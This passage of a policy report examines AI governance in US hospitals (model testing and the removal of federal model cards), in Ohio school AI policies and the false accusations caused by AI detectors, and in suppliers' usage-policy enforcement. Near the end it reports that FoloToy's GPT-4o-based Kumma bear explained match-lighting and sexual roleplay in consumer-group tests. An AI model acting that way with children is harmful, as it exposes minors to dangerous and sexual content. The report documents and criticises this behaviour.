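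The final rule removes only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 that ONC originally proposed removing, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The rule still removes the model cards, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed this. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the changes without singling out the cards.

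ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also argued that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Clinicians probably did rarely open the cards, since few people on a night shift have time to read about training data, but that isn't a strong argument for abolishing them. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check tools, and those staff need the information months before a nurse sees an alert. A better measure of the cards' value would be how many hospitals refused or adjusted a tool because of them.

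The argument about other regulators has gaps too. According to Nonalgorithmic, the FDA doesn't review many of the decision support tools inside record software as medical devices, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557. The cards made that rule easier to follow because one of the 31 facts was whether a tool used specific demographic data, which the hospital has to find out. From December 28, the certification rules will no longer require the vendor to tell the hospital, but the hospital must still make reasonable efforts to find out. If the vendor won't answer, the hospital can argue that asking was a reasonable effort, and it may well be right.

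Hospitals can require the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. A chain with 50 hospitals may get them, but a single rural hospital has little bargaining power because replacing its record system would cost far more than any one model is worth to it. New models are a bigger worry than existing tools, because vendors have already written cards for the existing ones and some may keep publishing them to satisfy large customers.

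### Which hospitals test

In 2023 the American Hospital Association's annual survey asked hospitals whether they had tested their predictive models on data from their own hospital or health system. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), the university's summary, reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, by checking whether the models worked equally well for different groups of patients.

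ONC, which funds the survey, reported in a September 2025 data brief that 73% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2023 had tested at least some of their models for bias, and 44% had tested all or most of them. Nong's figures seem to match the stricter measure. Tradeoffs, a health policy news outlet, reported that only 44% of hospitals using AI "tested them for bias", which suggests that the other 56% did no such tests. By ONC's count, about half of that 56% had tested some of their models.

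The brief also covers 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Among them:

| Type of evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose in a year from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. But the survey groups all predictive models together, including those that help with billing or predict which patients will miss an appointment. A hospital could therefore report testing most of its models without having tested the one that warns of sepsis.

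These figures are also self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded. If hospitals that test their models were more likely to respond, the true rates are lower.

Nong and colleagues found that testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports. The federal figures show how large some of these gaps are. They give the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models:

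| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another record vendor | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

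The gap in accuracy testing between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points to 35. The small fall among independents may be due to chance, since only about 170 of the independents that responded in 2024 used predictive AI, but they clearly did not share in the system hospitals' improvement. This fits the prediction that compliance rises with resources.

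Money is probably not the whole explanation. A health system can also test a model once and count the result for all its member hospitals, because the survey question covers data from "your hospital or health system". That may be why for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, report such high rates. A small member hospital can therefore truthfully report a local test even if most of the patients in the test data were treated in a city 200 miles away. The pooled audits under New York's hiring law have the same weakness.

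### Depending on the record vendor

In 2024, 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor, and about half had built some themselves. The vendor's model is convenient because it already runs inside the software that staff have open all day. A hospital that builds a model has already assembled its own patients' data, so testing is a small extra step. A hospital that switches on a ready-made model has not prepared that data and may have no one who can do the analysis. Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may have been designed for very different patients.

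The federal figures complicate this a little, since customers of the leading vendor test more than other hospitals do. This may be because they tend to be larger, or because a vendor with many customers can afford to give them testing software. The brief doesn't separate these explanations. If the vendor's help is the main reason, dependence on a vendor can increase testing, as long as the vendor chooses to support it. But a hospital that tests a vendor's model with the vendor's software, on measures the vendor picked, has a less independent check than its survey answer suggests.

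Depending on a vendor also limits what a hospital can do about a bad result. A hospital that built its own sepsis model can retrain it, but a hospital that bought one needs the vendor for anything beyond changing the alert threshold, complaining or switching the model off. If several hospitals test the same model separately and don't share the results, each may assume a poor result is specific to its own site.

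### Several bodies in charge

In ONC's survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one group or role as accountable for evaluating models. The most common were a special committee for predictive models (66%) and department heads (60%), followed by a general committee on decision support, a senior executive, and IT staff. A quarter of hospitals named four of these, and only 3% named none.

The brief compares this to banks, where the staff who run a model, a separate risk team and the internal auditors each check it. Having several groups check a model can be a sign of care, since each may find problems the others would probably miss. For example, an analyst may find that a model misses sepsis in older patients, and a head nurse may notice that its alerts arrive during the shift change, when nobody can respond.

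But the bank's three groups have different jobs, and the third checks the work of the other two. The hospital survey let people tick every body that applied, so a respondent who ticked four might be describing four separate checks or four committees that each assume another has done the work. Hospitals have seen this problem with surgical checklists, which a team can complete without making the checks.

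Another answer in the same survey suggests that responsibility for testing is diffuse. In 2024, 15% of the hospitals with predictive AI did not know how many of their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know how many had been tested for bias. The survey was meant to be answered by the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically its chief information officer. If, as it seems, these answers are part of the same total as the others, only about 3% of hospitals reported that they had tested no models for accuracy and about 5% that they had tested none for bias. Yet nearly all the hospitals had named someone as accountable.

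This doesn't settle the question, because a chief information officer in a large system may not have seen the committee's results. The brief does not report whether hospitals with four accountable bodies test more than those with one, which would help. A more practical question is who can switch a model off the same day. Several bodies can share the checking, but if they also share the decision to switch a model off, one that everyone doubts may keep running until the next meeting.

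### Alerts that staff ignore

Even a well-tested model depends on how nurses and doctors respond to its alerts, and they ignore many of them. A 2006 review of drug-safety alerts found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Those alerts came from fixed rules rather than AI, but doctors probably override AI alerts for the same reasons.

At the Michigan hospitals' rate, a hospital with 100 patients would get alerts for 18 of them. If each alert took five minutes to check, staff would spend an hour and a half finding about two patients with sepsis, whom doctors might already be treating. A nurse who dismissed all 18 alerts without looking would be right in about 16 cases. Lipsky's argument about caseloads suggests that busy staff will do roughly that, which isn't obviously unreasonable.

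If staff often override a sepsis model's alerts, they may be careless or the model may be bad. The hospital can't tell which from the override rate alone, so it has to check what happened to the patients whose alerts were dismissed. If nearly all of them were fine, the alert threshold is probably too low. If many had sepsis, staff have stopped paying attention to a model that could have helped.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record the alerts staff override, the outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. It points to a Medicare pilot called WISeR, in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and clinicians then approved about 58% of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The software may be designed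 to refer every doubtful case to a person, which would explain some of the difference. But these records matter because the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on refused care.

### AI tools that nobody approved

A hospital can test only the tools it knows about. Generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes and summaries, is now more common in US hospitals than predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Hospitals have bought many of these tools, but a doctor can also use a public chatbot on a phone without the hospital knowing.

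In January 2026 Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software, published a survey of more than 500 health professionals and administrators. About 40% knew of colleagues who used AI tools their organisation had not approved, nearly 20% had used such a tool themselves, and about 10% had used one for patient care. The company sells approved alternatives, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But people tend to under-report breaking their employer's rules, so the true share could be higher.

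The most common reason people gave was that the tools made their work faster, and many added that the approved tools were worse or did not exist. The Veterans Administration doctors who used a list of planned admissions to treat outpatients had likewise found a real need that the rules did not meet. But those doctors knew what treatment they were giving, while nobody has checked how well a chatbot's answers suit a particular hospital's patients. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a chatbot may also be sending private data to a company that has no agreement with the hospital.

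Unapproved use also weakens the duty under Section 1557, because a hospital's list of decision support tools won't include a chatbot on a doctor's phone. A strict ban might make this worse if staff became less willing to admit what they use. Offering an approved tool that does the same job seems more promising, but the hospital would have to test that tool too.

### Cost, staff and secrecy

Hospitals have fair reasons for testing less than they could. Suppose a hospital has 20 predictive models and one analyst, who needs two weeks to test each model. The first round would take 40 weeks, and any vendor update could require retesting that model. A hospital that loses money on its operations may have to choose between employing the analyst and employing a nurse.

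Small hospitals also have too few cases to test a model well, which money can't fix. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, 7% of them with sepsis, has 70 cases to test a model on. If the model catches a third of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. Testing for bias is even harder. If ten of the 70 patients belong to a minority group and the model catches three of them, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The hospital would need many years of records to learn much, and by then the vendor would have replaced the model. For such hospitals, "reasonable efforts" may have to mean relying on tests that others have run on similar patients.

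Vendor secrecy is a weaker excuse for not testing a model's accuracy. The Michigan researchers compared the scores from Epic's model with what happened to the patients, which did not require seeing inside the model. Any hospital with enough patients and a capable analyst can do the same. Secrecy matters more when a hospital wants to know why a model did badly or has to find out whether race is one of the inputs.

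Hospitals have asked the government for help with this. In June 2026 HHS summarised what the health sector had told it about AI, and the requests included support with governance and with evaluating tools (Olsen 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). HHS abolished the model cards four months later.

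## Schools: district policies and what teachers do in class

Ohio law required school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, but let them choose almost everything in it. Most districts adopt some version of the state's model policy and let teachers decide what students may do with AI on a given assignment, so a student who wants to know whether a chatbot may outline an essay has to ask the teacher.

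### Ohio's requirement

The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required the state education department to write a model policy by the end of 2025. It also requires every district, community school (charter school) and STEM school to adopt a policy, which may simply be the department's model. The section sets no minimum content for a local policy and no penalty for missing the deadline. By May 2026, at least seven states had laws requiring district policies, according to Langreo's *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (2026) in Education Week.

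Andrew Brenner, who chairs the Ohio Senate's education committee, told the Dayton Daily News that it was time for schools to decide how they were going to use AI. But a school board could comply with the law at a single meeting without making many decisions of its own. Cleveland's board unanimously passed its policy on June 23, a week before the deadline, and Signal Cleveland found that entire sections matched the state's wording.

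Another Ohio district copied the state's text even more closely. Its policy, which Neola's *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2025) reproduces as revised in April 2026, includes the state's advice to "districts and schools" about other policies they may want to consider. The district kept the ban on unapproved tools but left out two useful sentences. One barred teachers from setting work that requires a tool the district can't provide, and the other called for telling people which tools the district has approved.

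Copying the state's policy can be reasonable. A small district may have nobody who can write a better one, and a shared text saves hundreds of boards from doing the same work. Some districts did much more than copy. The superintendent of Mad River Local Schools, near Dayton, told WHIO-TV in *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* that the district had worked on its policy for about three years. The resulting "playbook" lists approved tools and gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate use.

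The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025), the state's model policy, leaves the classroom rules to teachers, who are to state in the syllabus or the assignment what students may do with AI and how to cite it. The policy also directs users to follow each product's terms of service, including age limits, which are set by the companies that supply the AI models. Students may use AI for support such as brainstorming, but AI-generated work "must not replace student work".

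How a teacher should establish AI misuse is a harder question. The model policy recommends that districts "specify procedures" for investigating suspected misuse, but it doesn't mention AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. In the district that copied the policy, the board left the procedures to the superintendent. Matland noticed that lawmakers also tend to pass such tasks to others.

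Ohio is fairly typical in this. Chalkbeat (2026), an education news outlet, reviewed guidance from the District of Columbia and at least 37 states and found that it often covered cheating in only a page or a few paragraphs. More than a third of states urge schools not to rely solely on detectors, but many of those states offer little else beyond an acceptable-use policy.

### Who decides, in 122 policies

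In *Study*, an analysis for the education site EdSurge, Britten (2026) sorted the published policies of 122 districts and schools in 38 states into five levels.

| Level | Students' use of AI | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encouraged | The district promotes AI and gives open access to it | 3.3% |
| 2. Guided | A formal framework defines approved uses | 27.9% |
| 3. Teacher-directed | Allowed only when the teacher explicitly authorises it | 44.3% |
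| 4. Restrictive | Tightly limited, with an emphasis on penalties | 17.2% |
| 5. Prohibited | No authorised use | 7.4% |

The 44.3% at level 3 probably understates how often teachers decide, because some level 4 policies also allow AI with a teacher's permission. Britten argues that leaving the decision to teachers replaces district strategy with "classroom-level improvisation" and can give students in the same building very different educations.

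State guidance seems to have had little direct influence on these policies. About 63% of the districts and schools were in states with official guidance, but only 15.6% of all the policies cited it. Citation is a crude measure of influence, though, because a policy can borrow text without crediting the source. Cleveland's board borrowed whole sections from the state.

Britten also thinks that a legal mandate produces local policies more reliably than advice does. That is plausible, and Ohio's deadline clearly prompted boards to vote. But the sample is not random and averages about three policies per state, so it can't show much about any one state's approach. It also covers only published policies, which may differ from what teachers do.

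### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Surveys give very different impressions of how many schools have AI rules. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), from the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), an association of school technology leaders, reports that 79% of the leaders who responded had AI guidelines in their districts, up from 57% a year earlier. But in a Gallup survey reported by Ash and Senseman in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, 82% of teachers had received no formal guidance on using AI in their own work. Of all teachers, 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had received none.

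In 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed principals, teachers, students and others. The project combined eight surveys with more than 16,000 respondents, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). eSchool News (2026) reports the main results. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, asked teachers about training.

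| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSN, early 2026 | 607 district technology leaders | The district has guidelines for generative AI | 79% |
| Gallup, early 2026 | 2,069 public school teachers | Formal guidance on at least one of ten work tasks | 18% |
| RAND, 2025 | Principals | The school or district has a policy on AI use | 45% |
| RAND, 2025 | Teachers | A policy on AI and academic integrity | 34% |
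| RAND, 2025 | Students | Teachers explicitly taught them to use AI for schoolwork | Under 20% |
| CDT, 2024–25 | Teachers | Some training or information about AI from their school | About half |

Differences in the questions CoSN and Gallup asked explain much of the gap between 79% and 18%. Timing doesn't, since both collected their answers during much the same weeks. If a district's only AI rule is a paragraph in the student handbook that bans passing off a chatbot's essay as one's own, its technology leader can report having guidelines while a teacher who wonders whether to grade essays with AI reports having received no guidance, and both are telling the truth. This is probably common, since Britten found that 65% of the policies were written mainly for students and only 22% explicitly for both students and staff.

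The two surveys also count different things. CoSN counts districts, so one with 20 teachers counts the same as one with 5,000, while Gallup counts teachers. CoSN emailed its survey to technology leaders, so those with a policy to report may have been more willing to answer. Gallup drew its teachers from a nationally representative panel.

District and teacher figures are much closer when the survey questions are similar. In CoSN's 2025 survey, 32% of districts had updated their academic integrity policy to cover AI. In RAND's survey that year, 34% of teachers reported a policy on that subject. The close match is partly luck because the surveys used different ways of counting, but it suggests that teachers are not simply unaware of policies their leaders have written.

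Some of the gap between district policies and the guidance teachers receive remains. By early 2026, 38% of districts had written a new policy specifically about AI, the kind most likely to address staff, but only 18% of teachers had received formal guidance on any of Gallup's ten tasks. Either the new policies contain little about teachers' own work or their contents never reached teachers. A survey of leaders and teachers in the same districts could distinguish between these explanations.

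When teachers do get guidance on AI, it often leaves the decision to them. Gallup found that 58% of teachers had no guidance on using AI to grade and give feedback. Among those who had some, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice.

Money seems to matter in schools as it does in hospitals, though the evidence is more limited. In RAND's 2023–24 survey, 13% of principals in the poorest schools reported having guidance on AI, compared with 25% in the richest. Among teachers Gallup surveyed, those in higher-income schools were also somewhat more likely to have received guidance in 2026, but most of it was informal.

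### A score of 30.76%

In autumn 2025, a teacher in Prince George's County, Maryland, sent a 17-year-old student a screenshot from an AI detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on a writing assignment. Part of the assignment described the music she listened to. She replied through the school's online platform that she had written it herself and asked the teacher to try another detector. According to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, the teacher did not respond and lowered her grade.

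The student's mother met the teacher in mid-November. The mother said the teacher had never seen the student's message and, after the meeting, no longer believed the student had used AI. The district declined to make the teacher available for an interview, so the mother is the only source for the teacher's side.

| | The district | The teacher | Companies that sell detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a detector | Advised staff in training not to rely on one, and did not pay for one | Used one anyway | Recommend it as one source of information among several |
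| Acting on a score | Warned that detectors can be inaccurate and inconsistent | Lowered the grade after a score of 30.76% | Turnitin: never the sole basis for action against a student. GPTZero: "not the final smoking gun" |
| Hearing the student | Gave no account of a required procedure in its statement | Met the mother about two months later | GPTZero: follow up with the student if a score causes concern |

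If a detector puts the probability of AI use at about 31%, it puts the probability that the student wrote the work at about 69%, so the score favoured the student. Edward Tian, who co-founded GPTZero, told NPR that a score below 50% on its scale means the text is more likely human. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that the software considers AI-written, and the company warns that scores of 20% or lower are less reliable. A teacher without training could easily confuse the two scales.

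The teacher went against the district's advice but may not have broken a rule, because advising staff not to rely on a tool is weaker than forbidding them to penalise students because of its results. The district stressed in its statement that the teacher had acted alone with software it hadn't bought, which was accurate but also shifted the blame to the teacher. The district could instead have told teachers what evidence they needed before lowering a grade.

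In CDT's national poll, more than 40% of teachers in grades 6 to 12 had used an AI detector during the previous school year. Chalkbeat found that half of the country's ten largest districts explicitly discourage detectors. But Broward County in Florida, also a very large district, is paying Turnitin more than $550,000 over three years. Paige Wyatt, a former English teacher, told Chalkbeat that she had paid for detection tools herself because students cheated so often and administrators didn't help her catch them. If a district refuses to buy a detector, teachers may therefore still use their own without the district knowing which ones.

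### How many flags are wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector will wrongly flag a noticeable number of students, because most essays in a typical pile may be honest. Take a teacher with 125 students who each write eight essays a year, or 1,000 essays in all. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of them, and that the detector catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest:

- *correct flags:* 80% of 100 = 80
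- *false alarms:* 2% of 900 = 18
- *all flags:* 80 + 18 = 98

So 18 of the 98 flags, nearly one in five, point to a student who did nothing wrong. The detector also misses 20 of the AI-written essays. The 2% is the share of *honest essays* that the detector flags. A teacher who reads it as the chance that a *flagged student* is innocent will be far too confident that the student cheated.

The result depends heavily on how much cheating there is:

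| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | About 20 | 55% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 500 | 400 | 10 | 2% |

Nobody can tell a teacher which row applies to their class. Chalkbeat cites a survey in which 70% of teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, but that figure includes uses many teachers allow.

A student's risk of a false alarm also grows with each essay. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per essay, a student who honestly writes 30 essays in a year has about a 45% chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are random. They probably aren't, since a student whose style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly. The Maryland student was accused over three assignments in two classes.

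These rates are illustrative, and measured rates vary widely. OpenAI reported in January 2023 that its detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In the example above, that would produce 107 flags, 81 of them wrong. OpenAI withdrew the tool within months. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of essays written for an English-language exam, but very few essays by American eighth-graders.

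Those tools are now old. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that one commercial detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, in longer passages. The claim that detectors don't work therefore looks out of date for the best of them, though this doesn't help a student whose teacher uses a worse one. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity at British University Vietnam, told NPR that popular detectors, including Turnitin and GPTZero, made both kinds of mistake and did worse when someone had altered AI text to seem more human. Students can buy software that does this, so the detectors may be worst at catching the students who try hardest to cheat.

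### Using a flag to start a conversation

John Grady, an English teacher at Shaker Heights High School in Ohio, also puts every essay through a detector. If GPTZero gives more than a 50% likelihood of AI use, he checks the document's revision history to see how long the student spent on it and how many edits they made. If the student spent little time and made few edits, he tells them that the essay was flagged and asks why. He told NPR that he estimates about 75% of these students admit to using AI. They then have to rewrite the essay for less credit.

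Grady's threshold alone would have cleared the Maryland student. The revision history is partly independent of the detector, so an innocent student would usually have to look suspicious on both before Grady raised the matter. The history can still mislead, because a student who drafts on paper and types up the result will seem to have written very quickly, and one who slowly retypes a chatbot's answer will seem to have worked hard. But the student gets to explain before losing any marks, and the penalty is mild enough that a mistake does limited harm.

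The 75% is not an accuracy rate, because some of the others may have cheated and denied it, and a frightened student may admit to something they didn't do.

Grady's method takes much more time than lowering a grade. If each of the 98 flags in the example took 15 minutes to investigate and discuss, the teacher would need more than 24 hours over the year. Lipsky's work on overloaded frontline workers suggests that many teachers would start skipping the conversation. Shaker Heights pays about $5,600 a year for 27 teachers' licences, which is little compared with the cost of the hours teachers need to use them well.

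To limit AI use, many teachers have students do more graded work in class with pencil and paper. Others could ask students to present their work aloud or explain how they responded to feedback. Christopher Harris, who directs a school library system in western New York, told Chalkbeat that teachers can control only the assignments they design, not what students do with AI.

### The case for leaving it to teachers

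The best argument for teacher discretion is that the same use of AI can help with one assignment and defeat the purpose of another, and no district could list every such case. A chatbot's outline may be harmless when a science teacher wants to see whether students can interpret an experiment, but when an English teacher is teaching them to organise an argument, the chatbot does most of the organising for them.

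Columbus City Schools, Ohio's largest district, drafted a policy that gives teachers discretion over how students use AI. Christopher Lockhart, the district's chief of information technology, said in WOSU's *Columbus City Schools to consider new AI policy giving teachers discretion* (2026) that a teacher might allow AI for brainstorming on one assignment, allow it for reviewing a finished draft on another, and let students use any approved tool on a third. Teachers who distrust AI could forbid it.

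Teacher discretion also makes sense while nobody knows which policy works. Justin Reich, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who hosts a podcast on AI in schools, told Chalkbeat that there was no evidence-based policy to follow and that "we're just making stuff up". If he is right, a detailed statewide rule would mostly spread one group's guess to every classroom. Letting teachers set different rules could produce better evidence, but only if somebody compared the results.

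District leaders make a similar argument about the state. In CoSN's survey, 69% wanted non-binding state guidance on AI tools for teaching. Very few wanted mandates, partly because leaders feared the state would require work without funding it.

Some educators find the lack of rules more restrictive than rules would be. Justin Wax, a principal in Louisiana, told Langreo that clear guidance frees teachers to consider whether they want to use a tool, because they no longer need to ask permission. At Streator Township High School in Illinois, some teachers were holding back because they didn't know what was acceptable, and school leaders were waiting for guidance from the state. By September 2026, Illinois had published 400 pages of guidance, which someone at the school will have to adapt for teachers.

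A rule can also fail because teachers cannot apply it. In July 2026 the school board in Manassas City, Virginia, rejected a proposal to add AI misuse to the student code of conduct, with penalties up to expulsion. One member, herself a teacher, objected that it would burden teachers without giving them a way to identify AI-written work. The member who proposed it complained that the code still did not mention AI misuse. Without a rule, a teacher has little to cite when a student has plainly copied from a chatbot, but a threat of expulsion makes each false accusation far more serious.

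### What students hear

A student with six teachers may have six sets of AI rules. The Columbus draft sensibly treats using AI as misconduct unless a teacher has allowed it, but students still have to know what counts as using AI. A college student quoted in a story carried by the radio station WASK wondered whether it was cheating to have ChatGPT summarise a reading, help with an outline or suggest improvements to an essay in her own words. Her syllabi prohibited using AI "to write essays and to form thoughts", which doesn't make clear whether any of these uses is allowed.

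A student could follow the written policy and still have to explain why detection software flagged their work. Ohio's model policy does not count ordinary grammar and spelling suggestions as generative AI. In the autumn of 2025, before the state's deadline, GPTZero flagged an English assignment by Zi Shi, a student at Shaker Heights whose first language is Mandarin. He told NPR that he had written it himself and used Grammarly only to clean it up. His teacher suggested that Grammarly might have set off the detector.

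Students' ways of coping don't make the rules any clearer. The Maryland student now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, even though she wrote them herself, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. Half of the students in RAND's survey worried about being falsely accused. According to the story WASK carried, students often avoid asking teachers what is allowed, because admitting to any use of AI might mark them as cheaters. Teachers then don't learn which of their instructions are confusing, or that a colleague has told the same students the opposite.

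## App developers: keeping to a model supplier's usage policy

The model suppliers whose terms of service apply in schools also write usage policies for app developers, the firms that build products on their models. These policies can forbid uses that the law allows. The supplier also looks for breaches and decides the penalty, which at worst is loss of access to the model.

### What the supplier sees

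Most app developers that use a commercial model never have a copy of it. When a child speaks to an AI toy, the toy's software typically turns the speech into text and sends it to the supplier's computers through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program send requests to another. The software usually also sends the developer's standing instructions, such as to talk like a friendly bear. The supplier's computers therefore process the whole conversation, but the text might contain no sign that the speaker is four years old.

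Suppliers check this traffic mostly by machine. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find content that might break its rules, while human reviewers checked that the classifiers worked. OpenAI also investigated unusual API traffic, warned or suspended customers who repeatedly broke the rules, and banned the worst offenders. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists similar penalties and also allows the company to slow or restrict a customer's use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow customers to appeal.

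Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application, and until that November they had to register it, according to the policy's changelog. OpenAI then switched to monitoring, so an app built on its model now goes ahead unless somebody objects. The Oakland project, by contrast, stopped because it lacked an approval.

### Two policies compared

OpenAI's revised usage policy took effect on November 20, 2026. *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, dates Anthropic's revision to November 12 of the same year.

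| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Products for minors | Allowed, but must not expose minors to age-inappropriate content or involve them in sexual or violent roleplay | Allowed, with extra safeguards such as age checks and content filters |
| High-stakes uses | No automated actions without human review in areas such as employment, housing and medicine | A qualified person must review the output, with authority to change it, in 11 listed areas |
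| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | No general duty in the usage policy, but a ban on deceit and impersonation | Required for all consumer chatbots, and for anyone who gets high-risk advice or is the subject of a high-risk decision |
| Law enforcement | Only with OpenAI's approval | No making or suggesting of decisions such as whom to arrest or charge |

Anthropic's rules for children's products are less strict than they first appear. Anthropic says in its guidelines that it will periodically audit organisations that serve minors. But if a developer has a high violation rate and has skipped the recommended safeguards, Anthropic "may ask" it to adopt them. The developer risks suspension if it refuses or the violations continue.

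Anthropic's policy is more specific about high-stakes uses. It treats ranking and rejecting job candidates as high-risk. If the employer with 400 applicants uses a ranking tool built on Anthropic's model, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the output before the employer acts on it, and the applicants must be told that AI was involved. A recruiter who opens the top 40 résumés and rejects the other 360 unread has probably broken the contract, even if New York's hiring law does not apply. OpenAI's policy also requires human review but does not define it.

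Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of August 2025 limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current version is broader and covers anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation. It still exempts internal analysis that is not the "ultimate" recommendation, so a developer whose app ranks job applicants can decide that the ranking is only analysis. If the app ranked 400 résumés, Anthropic would see the résumés and the ranked list pass through its computers, but not how many résumés the recruiter opened.

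These rules also affect whether a supplier qualifies for the EU AI Act's exemption for suppliers that clearly forbid high-risk uses. Both policies allow hiring and admissions tools with human review, so neither supplier could easily claim the exemption based on these texts alone.

### FoloToy's Kumma bear

The best-documented case of a supplier punishing an app developer began with a consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, November 2025) reported the group's tests of three AI toys for children aged 3 to 12. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and did worst.

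Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* describes how the bear gave steps for lighting a match and explained bondage and teacher-student roleplay. In one reply, it asked what would be "the most fun to explore". PIRG's researchers had raised the subject of sex, and few small children would do so in the same way. But the bear then added sexual topics of its own, and a small child might well ask about matches.

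OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. FoloToy, which had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then told PIRG that it had halted sales of all its products and begun a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". Reports differ on how complete the halt was. The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* describes the bear as still listed but sold out, while a news report on LexisNexis describes it as available at the usual price. The reporters probably checked on different days.

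FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a full week of review and testing. PIRG tested the bear again in December and found that it had improved, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The publicity and the suspension happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell which prompted the changes.

### Which model the bear used next

Accounts conflicted over which AI model Kumma now used. According to the report on LexisNexis, FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Particle News' *AI teddy bear returns to sale as confusion grows* reports that the news site Futurism had seen OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the choices in the toy's online portal. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed that FoloToy's access had been restored.

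The two accounts are compatible if Coze was the default and GPT-5.1 an option, as Coinlive's *AI Teddy Bear Returns After Chatbot Safety Controversy Sparks Alarm* describes. This is the most likely account of what FoloToy advertised, but it doesn't show that the GPT-5.1 option really used that model. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that in March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

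OpenAI and FoloToy could both be telling the truth as they know it only if the bear used GPT-5.1 through an account that OpenAI had not linked to FoloToy. FoloToy might have opened one under another name, as Landymore suggests, or bought access through a reseller. Otherwise the label naming GPT-5.1 was false. Landymore also suggests the bear may have used one of the models OpenAI lets anyone download, but GPT-5.1 is not one of them, so the label would still be false. Since November 2026 OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models, which should make resale easier to trace.

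### Who caught the breach, and what the penalty cost

PIRG found the problem, although the GPT-4o conversations ran on OpenAI's computers. In *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (Veltman, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's rules cover every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". OpenAI's classifiers may have missed Kumma's replies, or flagged them without anyone acting. An explanation of bondage may be acceptable in an app for adults, so a classifier without information about the product might not have flagged it.

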